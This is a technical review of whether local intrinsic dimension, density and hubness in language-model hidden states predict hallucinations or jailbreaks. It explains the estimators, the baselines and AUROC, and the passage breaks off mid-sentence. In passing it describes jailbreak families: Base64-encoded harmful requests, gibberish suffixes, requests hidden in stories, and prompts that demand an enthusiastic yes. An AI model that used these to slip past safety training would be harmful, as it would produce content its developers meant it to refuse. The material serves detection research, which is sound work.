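# Does local embedding geometry predict where language models hallucinate or can be jailbroken?

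## What would it mean to predict a hallucination or a jailbreak?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, appends it and repeats. The result is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false. These false answers are usually called hallucinations. Users can also write prompts, called jailbreaks, that get the model to write things its developers trained it to refuse. Developers would like to know which outputs to distrust before anyone acts on them.

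A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To try to predict hallucinations and jailbreaks, researchers have measured how these points are arranged relative to their neighbours, such as how close the neighbours are or how many directions they spread over, and asked whether the arrangement differs when the output is false or unsafe. Whether this works depends a good deal on what counts as a failure and which other prediction methods it is compared with.

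### From tokens to points in space

The model splits its input into tokens, which are often three or four characters long. A lookup table holds one fixed vector, the token embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector at every position, mixing in information from the tokens before it. The vector at a given position after a given layer is a hidden state. The word "bank" has the same token embedding in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans, but its hidden states differ because the earlier words differ.

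After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary item, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, set this out in a form that simplifies to:

$$h_L = (M_L \circ \cdots \circ M_1 \circ M_0)(x_1,\dots,x_n), \qquad p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_L + b)$$

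Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens so far, $M_0$ is the embedding table, $M_1$ to $M_L$ are the layers, $h_L$ is the last hidden state, and $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers.

In Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so the distance between two hidden states can be measured. A 50-token answer produces 1,600 hidden states, one for each token at each of the model's 32 layers, so every study has to choose which to use. Yin and colleagues use the last token's hidden state at a middle layer, while other groups average over all the tokens of the answer.

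The equation also shows that the model's confidence is computed directly from the last hidden state. A geometric score can therefore add information only if it captures something that the conversion to probabilities discards, or something that earlier layers held and the last one lost. Yin and colleagues argue that this loss is substantial.

### Three different targets

"Hallucination" has no single agreed meaning. In this report it means a fluent answer that is false or that the given source does not support. An answer can meet one condition without the other. For example, a summary that repeats an error in its source is false but supported. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, divides unsupported output into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material that nobody could check against the source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators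 Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) single out confabulations, a narrower category that matters for detection. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so a new random seed may change them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes correctly name the mutant protein KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly name KRAS G12D. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception instead gives the same wrong answer every time.

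The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak by intent, as an attack by the user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", so failed attempts also count. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, separates the attempt from its success. The attacker starts with a harmful request that the model would refuse and transforms it into a new prompt. The model responds, and a judge decides whether the response fulfils the original request. The judge does not see the transformed prompt, because that prompt may hide what the attacker wanted.

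So a detector might be predicting any of three things: that an input is unusual, that a prompt is an attack, or that the output is in fact false or unsafe. Invented cases show how freely these combine. (Base64, in the second row, is an encoding that rewrites text as a string of letters and digits.)

| Case | Unusual input? | Attack? | Failed output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question about a popular myth; the model repeats the myth | No | No | Yes |
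| A request for a cake recipe in Base64; the model answers it properly | Yes | No | No |
| A harmful request with a string of gibberish attached; the model refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
| A harmful request inside an ordinary-sounding story; the model complies | No | Yes | Yes |

A detector of unusual text would flag the cake recipe and miss both failures. Unusualness is also hard to measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the common detectors test whether an input produces atypical internal representations or unconfident predictions, rather than whether it comes from a different source than the training data. An input from a different source can still have a representation close to those of the training data if the model never learned features that distinguish the two.

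Labelling failed output is no simpler. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that the measured strength of a defence depends on how its testers define and detect a successful jailbreak. Hallucination studies differ even on how to treat refusals. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, drops them, while *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) counts them as hallucinations. The latter paper also shows that a poor labelling method can by itself shift a detector's score.

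### What the model's own confidence can already do

The cheapest detector uses the probabilities that the model computed while writing. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $s_1,\dots,s_N$, the average log probability is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $s_{<i}$ means the answer tokens before the $i$-th. If a three-token answer had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average is about −0.34. Flipping the sign gives the average surprisal, and raising $e$ to that power gives the perplexity, here about 1.4. Dividing by $N$ matters because the probability of a whole sequence shrinks with every added token, and without the division long answers would look doubtful merely for being long. Farquhar and colleagues use this correction but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

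Average log probability judges one answer. Length-normalised entropy judges the question, by sampling several answers and averaging over them. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, developed it for translation and speech recognition, using groups of models. For a single model and $S$ sampled answers $y^{(s)}$ of lengths $L^{(s)}$ it becomes

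$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L^{(s)}}\ln P(y^{(s)}\mid x)$$

A high value means that the model spreads its probability over many continuations, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different continuations even though they give the same answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) objects more generally that token probabilities mix uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

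Semantic entropy is meant to remove the phrasing. One samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and takes the entropy over the groups $C_i$:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i\mid x)\log P(C_i\mid x)$$

Two answers share a group if a second language model judges that each implies the other. $P(C_i\mid x)$ is the summed probability of the answers in a group, rescaled so that the groups total 1. A simpler "discrete" version uses the group's share of the samples instead. Suppose that seven of ten samples name G12C as sotorasib's target and three name G12D. The discrete semantic entropy is then −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. Ten unrelated answers would give 2.30. Ten matching answers give 0 whether they are right or wrong, so the method cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

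To compute P(True), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the model a question and its own proposed answer, offer the options "True" and "False", and measure the probability of "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, that probability tended to stay near 50%. The estimate improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt also included five of the model's own sampled answers for comparison. Farquhar and colleagues add up to 20 examples with known outcomes to the prompt, so their version requires labels. A cruder variant prompts the model to state its confidence as a number.

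The costs differ more than the formulas suggest:

| Baseline | Extra answers to sample | Other extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | None | None |
| Length-normalised entropy | 5 (Li and colleagues) or 10 (Yin and colleagues) | None |
| Semantic entropy | 5 (Li and colleagues) or 10 (Farquhar and colleagues) | 18 to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another, for 10 samples |
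| P(True), basic | None | One more pass through the model |
| P(True), with comparison answers | 5 (Kadavath and colleagues) or 10 (Farquhar and colleagues) | One longer pass |

### Probes

Researchers should also compare a geometric score with a probe, a small classifier trained on the same hidden states using labelled examples of right and wrong answers. A probe can be as simple as a logistic regression, which learns one weight per coordinate. If the probe finds failures that the geometric score misses, the hidden states contained information that the score did not capture. The advantage of geometry is that many of its scores need no labels, only stored points to compare against.

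That would be useful, because probes depend heavily on their training data. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. (They adjusted the whole model, so this is more than a probe in the strict sense.) When trained only on trivia questions, the model did quite well at separating new trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't, scoring 0.864 on the scale explained next. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 0.606, not far above chance. Training on LAMBADA and other tasks as well raised the LAMBADA score to 0.853.

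### Reading an AUROC

That scale is the AUROC, the standard measure in nearly all of this literature. It is the chance that a detector gives a random failure a higher risk score than a random success. Suppose a detector gives two false answers risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four false-true pairs correctly and gets one wrong (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing all four by ten wouldn't change the AUROC.

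On this scale, Farquhar and colleagues report 0.790 for semantic entropy, averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for length-normalised entropy and 0.687 for a logistic-regression probe. Li and colleagues found nearly the reverse. For question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored only 0.625, while perplexity scored 0.760 and a probe called SAPLMA scored 0.810. The two set-ups differ in many ways. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten, used a different model to judge meaning, included multiple-choice questions, and used a small neural network as the probe, whereas Farquhar and colleagues used a linear classifier trained on 400 examples per dataset. It is hard to say which difference mattered most, but a claim that a new score beats semantic entropy or a probe means little without knowing how strong that baseline was.

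AUROC also ignores how common failures are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts lead to a failure, and a detector catches 90% of the failures but also flags 10% of the successes. If the scores of the two groups form bell curves of equal width, the detector's AUROC is about 0.965, which is higher than any average above. Yet the detector raises 90 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is real. A stricter threshold that flags 1% of the successes reduces the false alarms to 99, but the detector then catches only 59 of the 100 failures.

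Test sets tend to hide this problem. Farquhar and colleagues left the source passages out of their questions because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. Jailbreak attempts are presumably rare in most ordinary traffic too. *The Illusion of Progress* therefore also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how the share of alarms that are real changes as the detector catches more of the failures.

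### Why geometry might help

Geometric detectors rest on the intuition that a model should be least reliable where its training examples were few or disordered. If so, the hidden states behind failures should lie in sparse or tangled regions, which statistics on neighbouring points should reveal. For false answers, Yin and colleagues suggest more specifically that true text is more structured because it is close to natural human language, while a hallucinated answer mixes the human writing of the prompt with text fabricated by the model. The hidden state of a hallucinated answer should therefore need more dimensions to describe.

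Applying this idea to jailbreaks requires specifying which stage of training is meant. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes attacks that use inputs fairly common in the model's original training text but poorly covered by its later safety training. A harmful request in Base64 is the standard example. Such a prompt lies in a region with few safety examples, though perhaps not one with little text overall. A detector might therefore miss the prompt when comparing it with ordinary text but flag it when comparing it with safety-training prompts.

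All of this is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. People often repeat popular misconceptions, so the false answers may well sit in a crowded part of the embedding space. The same paper describes another family of attacks that set the model's training to follow instructions against its safety training, for example by telling it to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes, and the wording of such a prompt need not be rare.

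## How is the geometry around a hidden state measured?

Most statistics in this literature are computed from the distances between a hidden state and its nearest neighbours in a reference set, a stored collection of other hidden states. Local intrinsic dimension depends on how quickly those distances grow from one neighbour to the next, and most density scores depend on how large they are. To measure hubness, one counts how many other points have the hidden state as a near neighbour.

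### Local intrinsic dimension

If points are spread evenly along a line, the number within a distance $r$ of one of them doubles when $r$ doubles. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in a solid block it grows eightfold. In general the count grows as $r^m$, where $m$ is the dimension, so the dimension can be calculated from how fast the count grows. This works even for a sheet rolled up inside a space of 4,096 coordinates, provided that $r$ is small compared with the bends in the sheet.

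The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a set of points is the number of directions in which the set really varies. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the same quantity around a single point. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, define it through the probability $F(r)$ that a randomly drawn point lies within distance $r$:

$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0^+}\frac{\ln F((1+\varepsilon)r)-\ln F(r)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

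This is roughly the percentage increase in the expected count when the radius grows by 1%. If $F(r)=c\,r^m$, the formula gives exactly $m$. The LID of the point is the limit of this value as $r$ shrinks to zero, and it need not be a whole number.

A real dataset gives only finitely many neighbours, so the growth rate has to be estimated. In their work on false answers, Yin and colleagues use an estimator from Levina and Bickel's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004). Let $Q_j$ be the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, and suppose $N$ neighbours lie within a ball of radius $R$. The derivation has five steps.

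1. Assume that the density of points, $\rho$, is the same everywhere in the ball. The expected number within distance $t$ is then $\rho V_m t^m$, where $V_m$ is the volume of an $m$-dimensional ball of radius 1. As the ball grows, new neighbours appear at the rate $\lambda(t)=\rho V_m m\,t^{m-1}$.
2. Treat the neighbours as a Poisson process, meaning that they turn up independently of one another at that rate. The log-likelihood of the observed distances is $\sum_j \log\lambda(Q_j)-\rho V_m R^m$.
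3. Choose the $\rho$ that maximises it. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\rho V_m R^m = N$, so the expected count equals the observed one.
4. Choose the $m$ that maximises it. After substituting step 3, every term containing the density or the volume cancels, which leaves $N/m+\sum_j\log Q_j-N\log R=0$.
5. Rearrange to get $1/m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j\log(R/Q_j)$. It is easier to fix the number of neighbours, $T$, than the radius, so set $R=Q_T$. The last term is then $\log 1=0$, and the average runs over the other $T-1$ neighbours.

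The result is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}=\frac{T-1}{\sum_{j<T}\log(Q_T/Q_j)}$$

with natural logarithms. In words, the estimate is one divided by the mean of the logarithms. Putting $T-2$ in place of $T-1$ makes it unbiased to a first approximation, as Levina and Bickel show, but with many neighbours the difference is negligible.

### A worked example

Suppose that two hidden states, A and B, have the following distances to their five nearest neighbours.

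| Point | Distances to the five nearest neighbours | Mean of log(Q₅/Qⱼ) | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 | 0.446 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.8, 1.85, 1.9, 1.95, 2.0 | 0.065 | 15.4 |

For A, the four logarithms are 0.693, 0.511, 0.357 and 0.223. Their mean is 0.446, and 1/0.446 is about 2.2. A's neighbours are spread over a range of distances, as they would be on a sheet. B's neighbours all lie near the edge of the ball, as expected in many dimensions, where most of the volume is near the edge. A ball of radius 1.8 has 81% of the volume of a ball of radius 2.0 in two dimensions, but only 21% in fifteen.

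The fifth neighbour is 2.0 away from both points, so a density score based on that distance would rate A and B the same. Multiplying all of A's distances by ten would make its surroundings far sparser but leave its LID at 2.2, because the formula uses only the ratios between distances. Which point looks unusual can therefore depend on the kind of score used.

Five neighbours are too few for real use. By Levina and Bickel's approximation, the variance of the estimate is $m^2/(T-3)$, where $m$ is the true value and $T$ is the number of neighbours. The standard error is therefore about 71% of the true value with 5 neighbours, 24% with 20 and 4.5% with 500. But more neighbours require a larger ball, and the density is less likely to be constant across it.

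That matters because uneven density can make low-dimensional data look high-dimensional. B's five neighbours could all lie on one straight line that passes 1.8 units from B. If they sit 0, 0.43, 0.61, 0.75 and 0.87 units along the line from the point closest to B, their distances from B are those in the table. The estimate is still 15.4, although the neighbours vary in only one direction. So a high LID may mean that a point lies in a complicated region, or just that it lies off to one side of the data.

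Yin and colleagues accept that constant density is unlikely for a language model's hidden states on real text, so they use an existing correction called GeoMLE. They estimate the LID for a range of values of $T$ on random resamples of the reference set, fit a curve to the estimates as a function of the distance $Q_T$, and extend the curve back to distance zero.

### The two-neighbour estimator

Another remedy is to use fewer neighbours per point and pool many points. TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, needs the density to be constant only as far as the second neighbour. For each point one computes the ratio $\mu=Q_2/Q_1$. If the density is locally constant, the share of points with a ratio of at most $\mu$ is

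$$F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log(1-F(\mu))=m\log\mu$$

The density cancels here too. To estimate $m$, one sorts the $N$ ratios, takes $i/N$ as the value of $F$ at the $i$-th smallest, plots $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$ and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope of the line is the estimated ID. The formula implies that half the ratios should lie below $2^{1/m}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.02 in forty. High dimensions are hard to tell apart because the ratios cluster near 1.

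A few extreme ratios can change the slope of the fitted line. On simulated 20-dimensional data with many outliers, Facco and colleagues got an estimate of 6.05 from all 2,500 points and 22.16 after discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios, which they do as a rule.

TwoNN gives one number for a whole set of points. The ratio at a single point is too noisy to be of much use. With only A's first two neighbours, for example, the LID formula would give 5.5 instead of 2.2. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to ratios that use more distant neighbours, such as the ratio of the fourth distance to the second. The resulting estimator, GRIDE, is less sensitive to noise and lets the user check whether the ID changes with the size of the neighbourhood.

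Yin and colleagues checked several estimators on 1,000 simulated points with known intrinsic dimension, placed in a space of 4,096 coordinates:

| Simulated data | True ID | Levina–Bickel | GeoMLE | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 8.63 | 8.65 | 8.78 |
| Sphere with noise | 10 | 11.45 | 9.64 | 13.97 |
| Normal distribution | 20 | 15.54 | 20.33 | 17.54 |
| Normal distribution with noise | 20 | 15.72 | 22.36 | 17.81 |

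The Levina–Bickel estimate is too low on the 20-dimensional data, which agrees with Levina and Bickel's finding that all the estimators they compared underestimate high dimensions. This may not matter for detecting failures. An error that shrinks every LID alike doesn't change the AUROC, but an error that is larger for some kinds of answer than for others would.

Noise is a deeper problem because the dimension of noisy data depends on the scale at which it is measured. Facco and colleagues simulated 50,000 points on a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave an ID of 2. In larger samples, neighbours were closer together, so noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose. They therefore recommend looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant.

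### Density scores

The simplest density score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, which is large in sparse regions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applies it to image classifiers. The method scales every vector to length 1, measures the distance from a new image to its $k$-th nearest training image, and flags the new image if the distance exceeds a threshold.

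This distance is only a stand-in for density. If a reference set has $n$ points, the share of them inside the ball is roughly

$$\frac{k}{n}\approx p(x)\,V_m\,Q_k^m$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density at the point. Ranking points by $Q_k$ is the same as ranking them by density only if $m$ is the same around all of them. A and B have the same $Q_5$, but their estimated dimensions differ so much that their densities are not even in the same units.

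A kernel density estimate uses all the distances and gives nearby points more weight. With a Gaussian kernel and leaving out constants, the score for a point $x$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where the $x_i$ are the reference points and the bandwidth $h$ sets how fast the weight falls off. With $h=1$ and only the five listed neighbours, A scores 1.88 and B scores 0.83. So this density score does separate the two points, even though the fifth-neighbour distance does not.

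The Mahalanobis distance replaces neighbours with a summary of a whole group. For a group with centre $c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the group varies in each direction, the squared distance is

$$\mathrm{MD}(x)=(x-c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-c)$$

Suppose a group of points has a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. A point 5 units to the right of the centre and a point 5 units above the centre are equally far from it in ordinary distance, but the first is half a standard deviation away and the second is five.

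The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a matrix estimated from 2,000 answers has no inverse. Researchers must first shorten the vectors or adjust the matrix, and the score depends on how they do it.

The distance also has trouble with inputs that are new but similar to familiar ones, as *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports. The fix proposed there is the relative Mahalanobis distance. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) writes it as

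$$\mathrm{RMD}_g(x)=\mathrm{MD}_g(x)-\mathrm{MD}_0(x)$$

Here $\mathrm{MD}_g$ is the distance to class $g$, such as images of dogs, and $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the distance to all the training data taken as one group. Distance in a direction unrelated to the classes adds about equally to both terms, so it largely cancels. The risk score is the smallest value over all the classes. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the relative version also becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate. Language models have no ready-made classes, so whoever applies the score has to choose a narrow group and a broad one, for instance correct answers and general text.

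### Hubness

The $k$-occurrence of a point, written $N_k(x)$, is the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Place one point in the centre and four around it at a distance of 1 to the north, south and west, and 0.9 to the east. With $k=1$ the counts are:

| Point | Its nearest neighbour | Number of points that have it as nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | East | 4 |
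| East | Centre | 1 |
| North | Centre | 0 |
| South | Centre | 0 |
| West | Centre | 0 |

The centre is a hub, and the three points with a count of zero are antihubs. Every point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours, so the average count is always $k$, and a hub can exist only if other points fall below the average. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measure the hubness of a whole set by the skewness of the counts,

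$$S_{N_k}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(N_k-\mu_{N_k})^3\right]}{\sigma_{N_k}^3}$$

where $\mu_{N_k}$ and $\sigma_{N_k}$ are their mean and standard deviation. A symmetric spread of counts gives 0, and a few very large counts give a high positive value. The five counts above give 1.29. To score a single new prompt, one can count how many stored points are closer to it than to their current $k$-th neighbour.

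Hubs become more common as dimension rises. Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each point appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The skewness of these counts was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100.

A point near the centre of the data is on average closer to the other points, in any number of dimensions. In a low-dimensional set this hardly matters, because most points have neighbours much closer than the centre. In a high-dimensional set, the distances between points are all nearly the same, so a modest advantage is enough to make a point one of the nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović and colleagues also prove that, for normally distributed data, the average advantage of a more central point keeps growing with dimension once the dimension is large enough.

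Skewness depends more on the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the data than on the number of coordinates. Across 50 real datasets, its rank correlation was 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with Levina and Bickel's estimate of ID. Radovanović and colleagues also shuffled the values within each column, which destroys the relations between columns and raises the ID. In one dataset with 216 columns and an original ID of about 8, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.83 to 5.49. Real data form clusters, and the hubs tend to lie near the cluster centres.

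Hubness partly overlaps with density. Antihubs are far from everything, so they also tend to have a large distance to their $k$-th neighbour. But a hub can lie in a sparse region, so a high count does not imply high density. In 100 dimensions, for example, nearly all points from a standard normal distribution lie about 10 units from the centre. A point much nearer the centre has few others around it, yet it can be closer to most of the data than a typical point is.

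Text embeddings have hubs too, but how many depends on the text. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) tested four pretrained models that turn a text into a single vector. With $k=10$, the skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 on a collection of newsgroup posts but only about 1.9 on news articles. For one of the models they trained themselves, they traced some of the largest newsgroup hubs to 268 texts that were empty or contained only spaces. Ten of these had counts above 100 and 252 had a count of zero, probably because the blank texts had identical vectors and the software broke ties in favour of the same ten each time. Duplicates can also make the LID estimate zero, because a neighbour at distance zero makes one logarithm infinite. They should be removed from the reference set first.

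### Choices that change the result

A score depends on the formula and also on the layer, token, number of neighbours and reference set that the researcher chooses. Each of these choices can change the score considerably.

**Layer.** ID changes from layer to layer. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models with 32 layers each. In four of them, the ID had a broad peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, Meta's OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The same layer number can therefore fall inside the peak in one model and outside it in another. Yin and colleagues add up the LIDs of all test answers at each layer and use the layer just after the one with the highest total. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao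 and colleagues (2026) often found a second, higher peak near the output, which they attribute to surface features of the words. They therefore select the first peak, skipping any early bump after which the ID soon climbs higher. They use ID only to choose the layer, and then train a probe on that layer. When a model has two peaks, these two rules can select very different layers.

Researchers usually measure the geometry at the last token because, in these models, only its hidden state can draw on the whole text. But the local intrinsic dimension (LID) can vary widely within a single answer. In one example from Yin and colleagues, the four tokens of the wrong answer "John Cusack" have LIDs of 7.54, 8.61, 13.34 and 5.05. Wang and colleagues argue that long answers often become repetitive or drift off the subject by the end, so they use the last token of the first sentence instead. The token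 that contains the answer itself might be better still, but finding it requires the correct answer or a second model.

**Number of neighbours.** The estimate is noisy with very few neighbours and no longer local with very many. Yin and colleagues use 500 of about 2,000 reference answers. In their tests, the average LID fell from about 30 to 6 as the number of neighbours grew, while detection kept improving until nearly the whole reference set was included. A score computed from so many neighbours probably no longer describes a neighbourhood, and may largely reflect where an answer lies relative to the data as a whole.

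**Reference set.** Adding points to the reference set changes the LID even if the number of neighbours stays the same. The estimate rose with more points in Facco and colleagues' noisy sheet but fell with a larger set of answers in Yin and colleagues' study. A LID of 12 from one study therefore cannot be compared with a LID of 12 from another. The LID also depends on which points the set contains, as in the earlier case of the harmful request in Base64.

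### A cloud of tokens or a cloud of texts

Researchers also use the term intrinsic dimension (ID) for measurements of two different sets of points. One set contains the hidden states of all the tokens in a single prompt, which gives one ID per prompt. The other contains the last-token hidden states of many texts, with one point per text. Shuffling the words has opposite effects on the two measurements.

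Cheng and colleagues cut books, web text and Wikipedia articles into 20-token sequences and used GRIDE to estimate the ID of the last-token states from 10,000 sequences at a time. They repeated the measurement on sequences from text whose tokens they had shuffled. The ID was lower for the shuffled text, and the peak in the middle layers largely disappeared.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured intrinsic dimension (ID) across the tokens of single prompts. They cut the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts into blocks and shuffled the blocks. The peak in ID rose as the blocks got smaller, and it was highest when every token was shuffled separately. Replacing words with unrelated ones also raised the ID. It was already higher with 10% of the words replaced, and it levelled off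 when around 40 to 60% were replaced.

Viswanathan and colleagues also built a last-token dataset from their own collection, using 20 tokens from each text. Shuffling lowered the ID in that dataset, as Cheng and colleagues had found, so the contrast does not come from different models or texts.

The single-prompt result is easier to explain. The tokens of a coherent text share a subject, so their hidden states vary together and need fewer directions. Shuffling breaks those links. Viswanathan and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the dataset result. In their main text, they say the ID is high because the texts in a dataset have little meaning in common, but in an appendix they say shuffling lowers it because shuffled texts have even less in common. Cheng and colleagues argue more convincingly that a trained model extracts many different features from meaningful text, so the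 last-token states of different texts differ in many ways. It extracts fewer from scrambled text, so the states differ in fewer ways. In support of this, they found no peak in untrained models and saw the peak grow during the training of Pythia, whose developers released intermediate versions.

Viswanathan and colleagues also put the typical ID lower for the tokens of one prompt (around 10) than for a last-token dataset (around 40). Their method needs prompts of roughly 500 tokens or more for a reliable estimate, which rules out most everyday questions, but it needs no stored reference set because the tokens of the prompt serve as one another's neighbours.

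Yin and colleagues compute LID across a dataset, comparing the last token of one answer with the last tokens of other answers. They expect false answers to have a high LID because they consider truthful text more structured. Shuffling destroys structure, which raises the ID of a single prompt but lowers the ID of a last-token dataset, the kind they use. The shuffling experiments therefore don't directly support their hypothesis, which has to be tested on actual true and false answers.

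## Did these measures work on earlier classifiers?

Researchers tried these statistics on classifiers, neural networks that assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes, before applying them to text generation. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2022. The networks were small by today's standards, and most of them classified images.

A classifier also ends in a softmax, which gives one probability per class. The largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, is the usual confidence baseline. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.70 and "dog" 0.25, the score is 0.70. Researchers wanted to detect inputs that someone had altered to fool the classifier, and inputs that belonged to none of its classes.

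### Why an altered image might have a high LID

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier of small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. Their most effective attack changed the photographs by an average distance of 0.37, which is less than 0.01 per value if spread evenly. The classifier got only 0.01% of the altered photographs right.

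Real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel grids. Researchers picture this part as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An attacker can change every pixel, and most such changes move the image off the manifold. Ma and colleagues therefore expected an altered image to lie close to the manifold but not on it, with neighbours from several classes. Together, those neighbours would spread over more dimensions than the neighbours of a normal image, so the altered image would have a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

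*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* also attributes imperceptible attacks to the gap between the data's intrinsic dimension and its number of coordinates. For simple two-layer networks, it proves that the gap leaves accuracy on normal data unchanged but makes the network easier to attack in directions off the data manifold.

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to derive the rise in LID mathematically. Suppose that an attacker moves a point to a new position $b$. Let $d_0$ be the distance from $b$ back to the starting point, $d_1$ the distance from $b$ to some ordinary data point farther away, and $F_b(r)$ the share of the data within distance $r$ of $b$. Apart from a small correction term, their upper and lower bounds both equal

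$$\mathrm{LID}(b)\approx\frac{\ln\left(F_b(d_1)/F_b(d_0)\right)}{\ln\left(d_1/d_0\right)}$$

As the point moves away from the data, $d_0$ and $d_1$ become more alike and the denominator shrinks, which pushes the LID up. The numerator can shrink too, so the formula doesn't guarantee a rise. The estimates did rise when Weerasinghe and colleagues moved 50 images from each of two collections. But they measured LID on raw pixels and moved images by up to 2.5 times the distance to a neighbouring image, which is a large change. The same effect probably gave point B its LID of 15.4 in the earlier worked example, where all its neighbours lay on a line off to one side.

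### Why high dimension makes attacks easier

Separate theoretical work considers the LID of the data before any attack. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) studies nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the class of the closest stored example. It proves that as the LID increases, it takes less noise on average to make a more distant neighbour the closest one. *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to search systems that return the items most similar to a query.

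The reason follows from how the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the count within distance $r$ grows as $r^m$, where $m$ is the LID, and the $k$-th neighbour is at distance $x$, then the nearest neighbour is at about $x(1/k)^{1/m}$. To take its place, the $k$-th neighbour has to move by a fraction

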